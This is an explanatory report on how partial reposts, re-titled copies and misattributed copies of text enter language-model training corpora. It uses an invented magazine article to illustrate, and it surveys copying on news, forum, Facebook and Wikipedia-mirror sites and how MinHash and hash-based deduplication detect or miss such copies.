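# Partial Reposts and Misattributed Copies of Text in Language Model Training Data

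## Kinds of copied text and how they reach a training corpus

A large language model learns from a training corpus, a collection of text that its developers take mostly from the public web. Much of the text on the web appears more than once. Newspapers reprint each other's articles, scraper sites automatically copy pages and sell advertising next to them, and forum users paste in passages to discuss. Some copies contain only part of the original, many have a new headline, and some credit the wrong person or nobody. Developers who collect billions of pages collect these copies too. The copies can affect how much of a text a model memorizes, whom it credits, and how reliable its factual claims are.

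In an invented example, Ines Carrow writes a 1,500-word article for a small magazine, *Tideway*, under the headline "The Last Winter Ferry". It explains why an island lost its winter boat, but mistakenly says the route carried 40,000 passengers a winter instead of 4,000. *Tideway* corrects the number on its own page a week later, but by then there are five copies, and all of them keep the error.

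- (a) A regional newspaper buys the right to reprint the article and runs it in full as "How an Island Lost Its Boat", crediting Carrow and *Tideway*.
- (b) A scraper site publishes the whole text under the original headline, with the byline "Dan Marsh".
- (c) A member of a travel forum pastes 300 words, including the passenger figure, into a 500-word post. There is no link and no mention of Carrow.
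- (d) Another member replies and quotes the pasted passage, cutting a few words and changing a spelling. The forum software puts the first member's name above the quotation.
- (e) A blogger has a language model rewrite the article in fresh words and posts the result as his own.

### Kinds of copy

A *partial repost* contains only part of an original text, often inside new text, as in (c) and (d). A *re-titled copy* contains all or most of a text under a different headline, as in (a). A *misattributed copy* names the wrong author or publisher, or names none. Examples (b) through (e) are all misattributed copies, including the forum post, whose author never claimed to have written the passage but didn't say who had.

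A *near-duplicate* shares most of its wording with another text without being identical to it. Fröbe, Hagen and colleagues (2021) note in *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* that there is no universal definition. Strict definitions allow two pages to differ only in things like timestamps and visitor counters. The looser definition they adopt counts two pages as near-duplicates if a reader would get the same information from both for any reasonable query. This can exclude pages with almost identical wording. Marsh's page and the corrected *Tideway* page differ only by a byline and one digit, but a reader looking for the passenger figure would get a different answer from each.

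Most corpus builders go by wording, because a computer can count it. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, represent each document as the set of its short word sequences and compare two sets by their *Jaccard similarity*:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either. With sequences of five words, and assuming none repeats, Carrow's article has 1,496 sequences and the forum post (c) has 496. They share the 296 that lie inside the pasted passage, so their Jaccard similarity is 296 / 1,696, or about 0.17, which suggests only a weak resemblance. *Containment* is the share of one text's sequences that also occur in another. The post's containment in the article is 296 / 496, so about 60% of the post comes from the article. *Beam Model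 Technical Report* (2026) uses containment to find test questions inside much longer training documents, where the surrounding text would make the Jaccard similarity low.

A *fuzzy duplicate* is a passage that matches another except for some replaced, added or removed tokens (words or pieces of words). The trimmed quotation in (d) is a fuzzy duplicate of the passage in Carrow's article. The term applies to passages, so a page can contain a fuzzy duplicate without resembling the source page as a whole.

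A *semantic duplicate* has the same content in different wording. The rewrite (e) is one, and so is a translation, the example in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026). *CuraWeb* (2026), a paper on building web corpora, treats literal and semantic redundancy as separate problems, because comparing wording misses copies that share none. Real rewrites usually keep some of the original wording. If the blogger's version leaves an islander's quoted remark unchanged, the page is a semantic duplicate that contains an exact copy of one sentence.

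One copy can be several of these things at once:

| Copy | Kinds |
|---|---|
| (a) Licensed reprint | Re-titled copy, near-duplicate |
| (b) Scraper's page | Misattributed copy, near-duplicate |
| (c) Forum post | Partial repost, misattributed copy |
| (d) Quoting reply | Partial repost, misattributed copy, with a fuzzy duplicate inside |
| (e) Model's rewrite | Semantic duplicate, misattributed copy |

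### From web page to training data

Corpus building begins with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Many developers skip this step and download the archive of Common Crawl, a foundation that crawls the web and gives away the results. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, describes a typical route, starting from 104 Common Crawl snapshots that run to the end of 2024. Little information has been lost at this point, because the archive holds each page's HTML, including any byline, links and date, along with the page's address and the time of the crawl. But the address is that of the page the crawler visited, so for copy (b) it is the scraper's, and nothing in the record points to *Tideway*. The post (c) and the reply (d) are probably on one forum page, and so would enter the corpus as a single document that contains the passage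 twice.

Next, an extractor strips out the HTML and keeps the main text, which removes much of the credit. A link's address is part of the HTML, so the words "first published in *Tideway*" may survive without it. Bylines and dates are often in a header or a hidden tag outside the body of the article, so they can be lost too. *CORTEX* (2026) reports that Resiliparse, the extractor the Olmo 3 team used, does not reliably return structured metadata such as the publication date, and the CORTEX developers ran a second extractor to get it. Their comparison of pipelines lists the web corpora C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC as lacking a metadata extraction step. So the newspaper's reprint, which credited Carrow properly on the web, can enter the corpus as a misattributed copy, and the original can lose its attribution in the same way.

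Extraction also changes how similar two pages look. If it removes the bylines from *Tideway*'s original page and from Marsh's, these near-duplicates may become exact duplicates. If it leaves 500 words of menus and advertisements on the scraper's page, the Jaccard similarity of the same pair falls to about 0.75, even though the article itself is unchanged. Fröbe and colleagues illustrate the problem with two pages that have the same article but different navigation bars.

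The extracted text then goes through filters, which in *Olmo 3* remove pages on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that are too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and pages not in English. None of these rules concerns authorship, but a filter can delete a byline by accident. For example, a rule that drops very short lines to remove menus will also drop "By Ines Carrow".

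If *Tideway* does not want its articles in training data, it can publish a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what parts of a site they may visit. Compliance is voluntary, as the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* explains. A cooperative developer can also add the magazine's address to a blocklist. Both measures cover only *Tideway*'s own pages, not the copies on the newspaper, scraper, forum and blog sites. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* objects that opting out by address works only for domains the rights holder controls. Tech Policy Press' *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment* adds that people who publish on someone else's platform often have no control over that platform's robots.txt file.

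The usual alternative is to attach a machine-readable notice to the work itself, so that every copy includes it. However, rights holders told the UK government that platforms frequently remove or replace such metadata when somebody uploads a file. Pasted text loses the notice altogether, because there is no file to carry it. The forum member who pasted 300 words of Carrow's article copied only the words, so the developer would have to search for their wording to remove Carrow's text from the corpus.

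Deduplication, the next step, does search by wording, but its purpose is to remove repetition. The *Olmo 3* pipeline first removes identical documents, then nearly identical ones, and finally strings of 500 bytes or more that recur inside documents. The last stage exists because comparing whole pages works poorly for partial copies. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that two pages can share a quoted passage and otherwise have little in common, so deleting one of them to remove the quotation also deletes its unique text. Which of the five copies survive depends on the detection algorithm and on the rule for choosing which copy to keep, which may have nothing to do with who wrote the text.

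The *FineWeb Datasheet* lists the fields in each record of one widely used corpus: the text, an identifier, the snapshot, the web address, the crawl date, the location of the archive file, the language with a confidence score, and the number of tokens. The records have no field for author, headline or publication date. The crawl date is a poor substitute for the publication date, because a crawler may reach a scraper's copy before it reaches the original.

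The address usually stays in this record. Before training, software splits the text into tokens and packs documents into sequences of fixed length. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes standard pretraining as adding only a marker at the beginning of each document. The developer can look up where a text came from, but the model's input doesn't include the address unless it also appears in the text. One exception is the method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), which places the web domain above each document for the first 90% of training and omits it for the last 10%, so that the model also works without it. For copy (b), that domain would be the scraper's.

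Pretraining itself consists of predicting the next token, over and over. For each position in a document the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares this with the token that really follows. The loss for a document with n predictions is

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(next token | all tokens before it)

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.01, that position adds 4.6 to the sum. At 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.99 it adds 0.01. The program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. The tokens of every surviving copy count towards the loss, even when two copies, such as (c) and (d), are in the same document. If deduplication removed nothing, the model would train on Carrow's 300-word passage four times in identical form, from the original and copies (a) to (c), and once in the altered form of (d). To study the effect of particular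 texts, researchers often train an existing model further on new documents with the same objective, which is called *continued pretraining*.

### Retaining a text and knowing its author

*Memorization* is a model's retention of specific text from its training data. Researchers detect it by testing whether the model reproduces the text or gives it unusually high probability.

In prompted completion, the researcher gives the model the opening of a passage and lets it continue, usually by taking the most probable token each time. If the continuation matches the training text for a set number of tokens, the passage counts as memorized. The Stanford AI Lab describes this as the most widely adopted measure, but warns that a match does not prove memorization. Some text is predictable, so a model that has learned medical abbreviations could correctly continue a standard list of them without having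 been trained on that list. To establish memorization, one needs to know what the model would have written if the passage had never been in its training data.

*Membership inference* tests whether a given text was in the training data. The researcher computes a score from the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's tokens, then checks how well the score separates texts in the training data (members) from other texts (non-members). This is measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) uses artificial passages written for this test, with a coin flip deciding whether each goes into the training data. Without random assignment, the two groups might differ in age or style,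 and the score could reflect that difference instead of membership. Membership inference can also detect memorization too weak for the model to reproduce the text.

A researcher cannot use either test alone to determine which copy the model learned from. Suppose *Tideway* blocks every crawler and the scraper blocks none. A model could then complete Carrow's article after training on Marsh's page, and the magazine might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the developer had ignored its robots.txt file.

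Settling such a dispute requires *provenance*, the record of where a text came from, including its author, publisher, date and licence. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) uses the word similarly, for the sourcing, creation and licensing history of whole datasets. A provenance record can be wrong as well as missing. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes "license laundering", in which someone, usually not the owner, redistributes a work under an incorrect licence. If the scraper put an open licence on its site, a developer who wanted only openly licensed text might include Carrow's article in good faith. Kandpal and colleagues excluded sources when they were not confident that the licence came from the copyright holder, but they acknowledge that some wrongly licensed text may have got through. Partial reposts add to the difficulty because a government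 publication in the public domain can quote a book that is still in copyright.

A model can learn a text without learning who wrote it. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as often oblivious to the sources of their knowledge and notes that standard pretraining does not account for the need to cite them. Next-token training can link Carrow's name to her article only if some document contains both the name and something recognizable from the article. A model might recite the ferry story and credit Dan Marsh, whose name appeared directly above it. It might also learn from a contributors' page that Carrow writes for *Tideway*, but not connect her with any sentence of the article.

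Training a model on these pages raises three questions. The first is about memorization. Do the extra copies make the model more likely to retain Carrow's wording, and does an excerpt, an altered quotation or a rewrite have as much effect as a full copy? The second is about source attribution, *naming the author, publisher or document from which a text or claim comes*. When asked about the passage, does the model attribute it to Carrow and *Tideway*, to Marsh, to the forum, or to a source that does not exist? The third is about factual reliability. Does the model give the figure of 40,000 passengers with more confidence because five copies repeat it, even though all five repeat the same mistake? Direct measurements of forum reposts like (c) and (d) in training corpora are scarce, so some of the evidence has to come from news sites and synthetic text.

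## Surveys of copying on news sites, forums and social media

Most measurements of copied articles come from news sites. A news article usually has a date, an outlet and a byline, so researchers can often work out which version came first and whether a later one gives credit. Studies of forums and social networks have mostly counted other things, such as quoted replies, chain messages and repeated links. Some studies count articles and others count characters or sentences, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

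### The extent of copying between news outlets

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, randomly sampled 200,000 English articles from CC-News, Common Crawl's archive of news pages. The articles date from 2017 to 2019 and come from 6,877 outlets. The researchers split the first 2,000 characters of each article into five-word sequences and looked for pairs of articles from different outlets with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.6. They estimated the similarity with MinHash, which compares short numerical summaries, because comparing the full text of every pair would take about 20 billion comparisons.

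They found a near-copy at another outlet for 37,705 articles, or 18.9% of the sample. They then joined the matching pairs into *copy chains*, groups of reports that a detector links as copies of one another. Of the 12,243 chains, 7,550 spanned two outlets, 3,858 spanned three to five, 670 spanned six to ten, and 165 spanned 11 to 50. Keeping one article from each chain would remove 25,462 articles, about 13% of the sample.

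The figure of 18.9% is a lower bound because the sample contains only about 28% of the corpus. If an article has exactly one copy elsewhere in CC-News, the chance that the copy is also in the sample is about 28%, so the detector will usually miss it. For an article with five copies, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%. The survey therefore misses small chains more often than large ones, and the large ones it finds are incomplete. It also misses reworded copies.

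Some errors go in the other direction. The researchers labelled 150 of the detected pairs by the reason for the match, and 27 were not copies at all:

| Kind of dependence | What it means | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wire copy | Both outlets carry the same news-agency story | 52 |
| Same owner | Titles in one media group share an article | 40 |
| Syndication | Both carry licensed material from a source other than an agency, such as a column | 22 |
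| Press release | Both reproduce the same release or statement | 8 |
| Aggregator | One outlet republishes the other's article | 1 |
| Detector error | Different stories share boilerplate, such as a login page | 27 |

The false matches don't seem to inflate the total much. When the researchers removed every line that occurs in at least 20 articles, the proportion of real copies among the labelled matches rose from 82% to 97%, while the share of linked articles stayed at 18.9%. The threshold also makes little difference, with a share of 19.9% at 0.5 and 17.4% at 0.7.

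The split between kinds is less certain. An AI assistant drafted the labels, and two authors checked 100 pairs without seeing its labels. They agreed every time on whether one text depended on the other, but chose the same label for only 84 pairs. Seven of the 16 disagreements were between wire copy and shared ownership, because newspapers with the same owner often carry the same agency story.

Of the 123 real matches, 114 came from wire copy, shared ownership or syndication, so most of this copying was probably authorized, like the reprint (a) of Carrow's article. CC-News collects from news outlets, so scraper sites like Marsh's may be rare in it. The articles also date from 2017 to 2019, before a blogger could have a language model rewrite an article well for almost nothing, so the survey cannot show how common copies like (e) have become.

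A detector that compares whole articles is also likely to miss partial reposts. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, searched for shorter matches in 2.55 million documents that French news media published online in 2013. Their data cover 86 outlets, including newspapers, broadcasters, online-only sites and the news agency AFP, along with Reuters' French dispatches. They used a clustering algorithm to group documents about the same event, then searched each document for passages identical to text already published about that event.

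Of the text, 32.6% was original, the same proportion as if every original passage had been published once and copied in full twice. More than 73% of the documents contained some text from another outlet. But when an outlet copied from an article, it reproduced only 9.4% of the article on average, so the typical copy was a partial repost.

This helps explain why copying looks so much more common in the French data than in CC-News. If two articles of equal length share 9.4% of their text, their Jaccard similarity is 0.094 / 1.906, or about 0.05. Metales and colleagues would not have counted such a pair. The French figure also covers only the third of the documents (851,864) that the algorithm could assign to an event with more than ten documents from at least two outlets. Most of the others came from local newspapers, whose stories other outlets often didn't cover, so they probably contain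 less copying.

On average, a story reached another outlet's readers 169 minutes after it was first published. In a quarter of cases it took less than four minutes, which is too fast for crawl dates to show which outlet published first.

The French algorithm finds only identical wording, so it counts a paraphrase as original. Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Rewrite the News*, compared sentences by meaning. They took 1,037 English articles from the Slovenian Press Agency (STA) and 237,551 articles that 15 foreign agencies had supplied to it in seven languages, from periods of about four weeks in 2023 and 2025. STA has few correspondents abroad, and its journalists routinely build reports from this material. They used a language model to represent the meaning of each sentence as a list of numbers, called a vector. They matched sentences from the same day whose vectors were similar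 enough, discarded matches where the foreign article had arrived after STA wrote its own, and kept the earliest foreign source for each sentence. This left 1,087 pairs.

In 493 of these pairs the STA sentence was in the middle of its article, in 391 near the end, and in 203 near the beginning. The journalists apparently wrote their own openings more often and took later material from abroad. In CC-News, by contrast, the first 2,000 characters are usually enough to reveal a full reprint.

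Only 4.4% of the matches were one-to-one, meaning that neither sentence matched any other. Kuntur and colleagues conclude that reuse is rarely literal and that journalists mostly paraphrase, summarize and merge. That is plausible, but the 4.4% measures how sentences line up, not how much wording they share. On a set of labelled sentence pairs, their method also gave high average scores both to real paraphrases and to pairs that only looked like paraphrases, so some of the matches may be independent reports of the same fact. The overall rate is also uncertain, because the abstract gives 52% of STA articles, while the detailed results list 387 of 1,037, or 37%, after false matches were removed.

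### New headlines and missing credits

Horne and Adalı (2018), in *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers*, looked at what else changes when an outlet republishes a full article. They studied more than 54,000 articles published between April and July 2017 by 92 outlets, including mainstream newspapers, hyper-partisan sites, conspiracy sites and satire sites. They described each article by its words, giving more weight to words that were frequent in that article but rare in others. Two articles from different outlets counted as copies if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical word profiles, was above 0.90, a level at which the texts are almost the same word for word. Of the 92 outlets, 67 had at least one article in such a pair.

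In 58.57% of the copies, the headline differed noticeably from the original. Some changes were harmless. For example, the broadcaster PBS gave an Associated Press story about new ways to track schools a longer headline on the same subject. Others changed the apparent subject of the article. USA Today reported that Trey Gowdy, the new chair of a congressional committee, planned to de-emphasize its Russia investigation. The site Freedom Daily ran the same text under the headline "BREAKING Trey Gowdy Exposes Massive Scam By Hillary And Obama". Training data that included both pages would pair one article with two headlines that make quite different claims.

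Mainstream outlets tended to change punctuation and other structural features, while alternative sites more often added negative or loaded words. But when alternative sites copied from each other, they usually kept the original headline. True Pundit copied more than 160 articles from The Daily Caller without changing any headlines, and credited the site each time, as The Daily Caller's free republication terms require.

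Most of the copies either cited their source or had the same byline as the original. A matching byline is not always reliable. Many writers did contribute to several outlets, but Horne and Adalı suspect that The D.C. Clothesline, a right-leaning site, was faking contributions by authors from the left-leaning Activist Post. If so, those pages name the right author but the wrong publisher, which makes them misattributed copies. Infowars, Veterans Today and Alternative Media Syndicate copied articles from RT, a news site controlled by the Russian government, without mentioning it.

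Credit was much rarer in the French data. Excluding text from news agencies, Cagé and colleagues found that only 3.4% of documents named the competitor whose words they had copied. This may be because outlets usually credit an article they republish in full but not a passage they lift from one. The two studies differ in country, year and method, so this is only a guess. If it is right, partial reposts are more likely than full copies to lose their attribution before a crawler reaches them.

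In a follow-up study, *Different Spirals of Sameness*, Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019) analysed 713,000 articles published by 194 sources between February and November 2018. They lowered the similarity threshold to 0.85 and matched each copy to one earlier article. Of the 194 sources, 160 had copied an article or had one copied. These formed five communities, which were roughly the US mainstream, the UK mainstream, left-wing blogs, right-wing and conspiracy sites, and a mixture of Russian state media and conspiracy sites. The vast majority of copied articles stayed within one community. Most communities had something like their own news agency, such as AP for the US mainstream and Tass for the Russian group. A false story could therefore appear on many sites that had all copied it from the same supplier.

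However, some articles appeared in more than one community. Infowars copied articles from PBS and CNBC, and in 2017 Fox News ran a series of stories that had appeared on Infowars days earlier under the same byline. A developer who blocks unreliable domains would therefore lose some ordinary reporting and keep some articles that first appeared on a blocked site.

Both studies treat the earliest version of a text as the original, which can credit the wrong source. The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, appeared to be one of the most copied sources in 2017 because it had posted the text of Donald Trump's speeches almost a day before mainstream outlets did. The problem is milder in the CC-News survey, where the earliest article in a chain was often a newspaper site's reprint of AP or Canadian Press material. A corpus builder who kept the earliest copy of each text would make the same mistakes.

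### Quoting and pasting on forums and social media

*Quantifying the Effects of Text Duplication on Semantic Models* (Schofield, Thompson and Mimno, 2017) reports on copying in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 posts from Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web. Researchers have used the collection to test text software since the 1990s. According to the paper, 1,151 of the posts are exact duplicates. In the rest, 25% of the tokens are partial reposts, in the form of quotations from other newsgroup messages.

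These quotations are like the reply (d), in which one member quotes another. The count does not cover text pasted from a newspaper or magazine, as in (c). It may also be a poor guide to newer forums, because Usenet users often quoted the message they were answering, and users have less need to do this on a site that displays each reply under the post it answers.

On Reddit, researchers have counted repeated links, which add almost no text to a training corpus. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) found that users of the site's main video forum submitted 61,110 different YouTube videos in 2012, 11,297 of them more than once. It also cites a 2013 study by Eric Gilbert in which more than half of the popular images on Reddit were reposts. There appears to be no published measurement of how much article text people paste into Reddit, Hacker News or similar forums,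 so nobody knows how common copies like (c) are. None of the surveys described here tracks whether quotations from obscure authors come to be attributed to famous ones.

*Information Evolution in Social Networks* (Adamic, Lento and colleagues, 2014) provides better evidence about what happens to a text as people paste it. The study traced 4,087 texts that spread on Facebook in more than 460 million posts between April 2009 and October 2011. Most of the texts were jokes, warnings or appeals that asked the reader to repost them. Facebook did not yet have a button for sharing such a post, so people copied the text by hand and posted it under their own names.

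One of these texts began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers to post it as their status for the rest of the day. Users made more than 470,000 copies of an early version. Another 60,000 copies had "thinks that" in front, so the sentence followed the user's name and the anonymous slogan appeared to be the user's own statement. Other versions had "the next 24 hours" instead of "the rest of the day", and people who copied them passed the change on.

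The researchers compared each post with earlier posts by the user's friends and took the most similar one as its source. They defined the mutation rate μ as the proportion of copies that introduce a new edit. For the health care text μ was 0.11, so 89% of copies were exact. If each copy has an 11% chance of a new edit, a text has about a 50% chance (0.89⁶) of still being unchanged after six rounds of copying. The researchers measured the accumulated change by edit distance, the number of characters one must add or delete to turn one version into another. Changing "thinks that" to "agrees that" gives a distance of 10, from five deletions and five additions. The distance from the first version generally grew with the number of copying steps.

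The edits were not spread evenly along the text. Adamic and colleagues split the most popular version of each text into overlapping four-word sequences and checked how many other versions still contained each one. A sequence in the middle survived in 70.2% of them on average, compared with 59.3% for the first sequence and 50.3% for the last. The way people copy and paste probably accounts for much of the difference:

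1. The user drags the mouse across a friend's post to select it. Starting too late or stopping too early cuts off words at one end. Going too far picks up text from the page, and some posts did end with stray words such as "comment", "like" and "unlike" from Facebook's own buttons.
2. The user pastes the selection into a new post, which copies everything inside it exactly.
3. The user may then add a remark before or after the pasted text. Changing the middle takes more effort, because the user has to move the cursor there first.
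4. A friend copies the new version, including any changes, and the process starts again.

The content of the posts may also explain some of the changes. Many posts began with a word like "everyone" or "attention" and ended with a phrase like "if you agree", and people could drop either without losing the message. Adamic and colleagues could not separate this effect from the mechanics of pasting. Some users also retyped the text, which can introduce a typo anywhere.

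An article's byline is usually at the top, and a note such as "first published in *Tideway*" is often at the bottom. Anyone who selects text with a mouse can miss the ends, so if people copy articles the way they copied these Facebook posts, the credit is in the part they are most likely to lose. The exact survival rates may not carry over to articles, because the Facebook posts included instructions to copy them.

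Sometimes the changes affected facts. An alert about a kidnapped child circulated with the same car and number plate but different locations, including Edmonton in Kentucky, Edmonton in Canada, and Quebec. In other cases users pasted two texts together. One combination of an anti-bullying message and a message about a sick child was then copied exactly more than 10,000 times. A forum user could similarly join passages from two articles by accident and leave one author's name above both.

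The researchers also wanted to explain why a few versions of a text were so much more common than the rest. They used a simple model called the Yule process, in which every existing post is equally likely to be the next one somebody copies, and each copy has probability μ of becoming a new version. When μ is small, the probability that a version has exactly y copies is close to

P(y) = 1 / (y(y + 1))

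Under this formula, half of all versions occur only once, and one in a hundred has 100 copies or more. The largest texts on Facebook closely followed this kind of distribution. A crawl of such posts would probably contain a few strings that repeat very often and many fuzzy duplicates that occur once or twice. Removing exact duplicates would reduce each popular version to one copy but keep all the rare versions.

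### Wikipedia mirrors and content farms

Scraper sites are hard to survey because a researcher first has to know what they copied. Wikipedia is a convenient test case, since its full text is public and its licence allows anyone to reuse it with credit. Ardi and Heidemann (2014), in *Web-scale Content Reuse Detection (extended)*, split a June 2008 copy of Wikipedia into paragraphs and computed each paragraph's hash, a short code that changes if the text changes at all. They then looked for the same hashes in a Common Crawl archive from 2009 and 2010.

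Researchers found Wikipedia paragraphs in about 136,000 sections of websites and examined the 40 sections with the most matches by hand. Five belonged to Wikipedia or its sister projects, and 31 were wholesale clones run by other people. Thirteen of these clones linked from one to the next in a ring and carried advertisements on every page. Three other sites used Wikipedia text to attract search traffic, including one that promoted a particular stock. The search missed lightly edited copies because it compared codes computed from each paragraph's text, and changing one character changes the code.

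The same researchers also looked for repetition without choosing a source in advance. They took 100 text fragments at random from those that occurred more than 100,000 times in the crawl. Of these, 83 were parts of page templates, such as menus and forms, and one came from a copy of an article in The Times of London with an advertisement for travel insurance inserted. Most heavily repeated text on the web seems not to be copied writing, so a raw count of repeated passages is a poor measure of how often people copy articles.

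Ardi and Heidemann mention that content farms, sites that publish large amounts of cheap text to earn advertising money, also repost discussion forums. They did not count these sites, and there seem to be no measurements of how many forum threads such sites repost. Content farms can spread partial reposts to more sites. If one copied the thread with posts (c) and (d), Carrow's passage would appear on a second site, still without her name.

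*Wikipedia Text Reuse* (Alshomary, Völske and colleagues, 2018) compared all of English Wikipedia with a 10% sample of Common Crawl that contained 591 million pages. The method looks for passages that share short word sequences, so it can find copies with some edits. The survey found 1.6 million cases of reuse, on about 15,000 pages of 4,898 websites. There are many more cases than pages because one page can match many Wikipedia articles. In a test, the search stage retrieved only about two-thirds of the known cases, so there were probably more.

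The word "Wikipedia" did not appear on 94% of the pages, which breaks the terms of the licence. Nearly all the sites showed advertisements, and the reused text usually made up more than 90% of a page's main content. Alshomary and colleagues assume that the outside sites copied from Wikipedia rather than the reverse, which is reasonable because Wikipedia's editors discourage copying from elsewhere. The pages that don't mention Wikipedia are already misattributed copies when a corpus builder collects them, so no extractor could recover the missing credit from them.

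The most recent large example is Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared 883,858 of its articles, almost the entire site, with the Wikipedia articles of the same name. Of these Grokipedia articles, 56% have a notice at the bottom saying that the content is adapted from Wikipedia. The researchers split the articles into chunks, converted the chunks to vectors, and found an average similarity to Wikipedia of 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for those without it. These scores measure similarity of meaning, which would also be fairly high for two independently written articles on the same subject, so 0.77 does not mean that 77% of the text is copied.

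Some articles without the notice still contain exact copies. Grokipedia's page on the Mejia Thermal Power Station, an Indian coal plant, begins with the same sentences as Wikipedia's and repeats its grammatical mistake, "Commissioned on 1996". The shared mistake is good evidence of copying, because two writers are unlikely to make it independently. Checking for shared grammatical mistakes would not work on an article that Grokipedia had fully rewritten, because the model could correct the grammar and still keep a wrong date.

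## Which copies duplicate detectors find and miss

Researchers judge a duplicate detector by its *recall*, the share of real copies it finds, and its *precision*, the share of its matches that are real copies. A method can do well on one kind of copy and fail almost completely on another. Of the five copies of Carrow's article, the full reprint (a) and the scraper's page (b) are fairly easy to find, while the forum excerpt (c), the trimmed quotation of it (d) and the model's rewrite (e) are much harder.

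### Identical text

The simplest detectors compute a hash of each document and delete any document whose hash has already occurred. If the extractor has removed the bylines, Carrow's original page and Marsh's copy have the same hash, so the detector keeps only one. It misses the reprint if the extractor keeps the reprint's new headline, even though the rest of the text matches word for word.

Hashing smaller units finds more copies. Lee and colleagues report that the developers of C4, an early web corpus, hashed each paragraph and removed the repeated ones. This would remove the body of the reprint and any complete paragraphs in the forum excerpt, but it would miss a copied paragraph if even one character had changed.

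RealNews, a corpus of news articles, was deduplicated by hashing only the first 100 characters of each document. This method misses a copy with a new headline if the extracted text includes the headline. It also misses a copy of a wire story if the opening has changed slightly. In another corpus, Lee and colleagues found two articles that were identical except that one began "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other "(AP)". The method can also delete articles that aren't copies if a site puts the same 100 characters at the top of every page.

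### Nearly identical documents

MinHash tolerates small differences between documents. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe a typical setup, which they used to build a corpus of 15 trillion tokens:

1. Split each document into overlapping five-word sequences.
2. Apply a hash function that gives every sequence an effectively random number, and keep only the smallest number.
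3. Repeat this with 112 different hash functions. The 112 smallest numbers are the document's signature.
4. Divide the signature into 14 bands of eight numbers.
5. Link two documents if all eight numbers agree in at least one band.
6. Join linked documents into clusters, and keep one randomly chosen document from each cluster.

The signature works because, if a program pools the sequences of two documents, each sequence is equally likely to get the smallest random number. The two documents have the same minimum only if that sequence occurs in both. The probability of this is the number of shared sequences divided by the number in the pool, which is the Jaccard similarity s.

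All eight numbers in a band therefore agree with probability s⁸. A band fails to match with probability 1 − s⁸, and all 14 bands fail with probability (1 − s⁸)¹⁴. In general, with b bands of r numbers each,

P(link) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Lee and colleagues use the same formula with the letters swapped. The bands also save a lot of computation, because the program can sort documents by band and skip comparing most pairs. Developers call this locality-sensitive hashing.

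*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) uses longer bands and many more of them. The formula gives these chances of a link under the two settings:

| Jaccard similarity | 14 bands of 8 (FineWeb) | 450 bands of 20 (RefinedWeb) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | about 1 in 80,000 | about 1 in 3 trillion |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | almost 100% |

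The longer bands give a sharper cut-off, but they need 9,000 hashes per document instead of 112. Penedo and colleagues chose 112 because they decided that the savings in computing and storage were worth the extra uncertainty near the threshold.

Carrow's article and the reprint (a) share all 1,496 sequences in the body. Their headlines add four sequences to one text and six to the other, so the similarity is 1,496 / 1,506, or 0.993, and a link is practically certain. With its menus and advertisements left in, Marsh's page has a similarity of about 0.75, and the FineWeb setting has a 23% chance of missing it even though it is a complete copy.

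The forum post (c) shares 296 of 1,696 sequences with the article, so s = 0.1745 and s⁸ is about 0.00000086. With 14 bands, the chance of a link is about 1 in 80,000, although 60% of the post comes from Carrow. The chance is probably lower still, because the corpus contains the whole forum page as one document. If that page has 3,000 different sequences, the similarity falls to 0.07 and the chance of a link to about 1 in 117 million.

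MinHash also misses small changes that matter to a reader. Correcting 40,000 to 4,000 alters only five sequences. If a crawler reaches *Tideway* after the correction, the corrected page, the reprint and Marsh's page will almost certainly be in one cluster. Keeping one of the three at random then preserves the wrong number two times out of three.

This assumes that all three pages come from the same crawl. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each of their 96 Common Crawl snapshots separately, because removing duplicates across all of them gave their models little benefit. Copies in different snapshots were never compared, so an article that stays online for years can remain in the dataset once for every snapshot that includes it.

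Clustering could merge documents that are not copies of each other. If A resembles C and B resembles C, all three go into one cluster, however different A and B are. Metales and colleagues checked their copy chains for this problem. Of the 4,974 chains with at least three articles, 5% contained a pair with a similarity below 0.6, and none contained a pair below 0.3. At this threshold, most clusters of news articles seem to contain only copies of each other.

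Some developers add a second check to remove false links. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a pipeline with the same 14 bands of eight, applied to five-character sequences, which accepts a pair only if its estimated similarity is above 0.8. Lee and colleagues computed the edit similarity of each candidate pair, which is

1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

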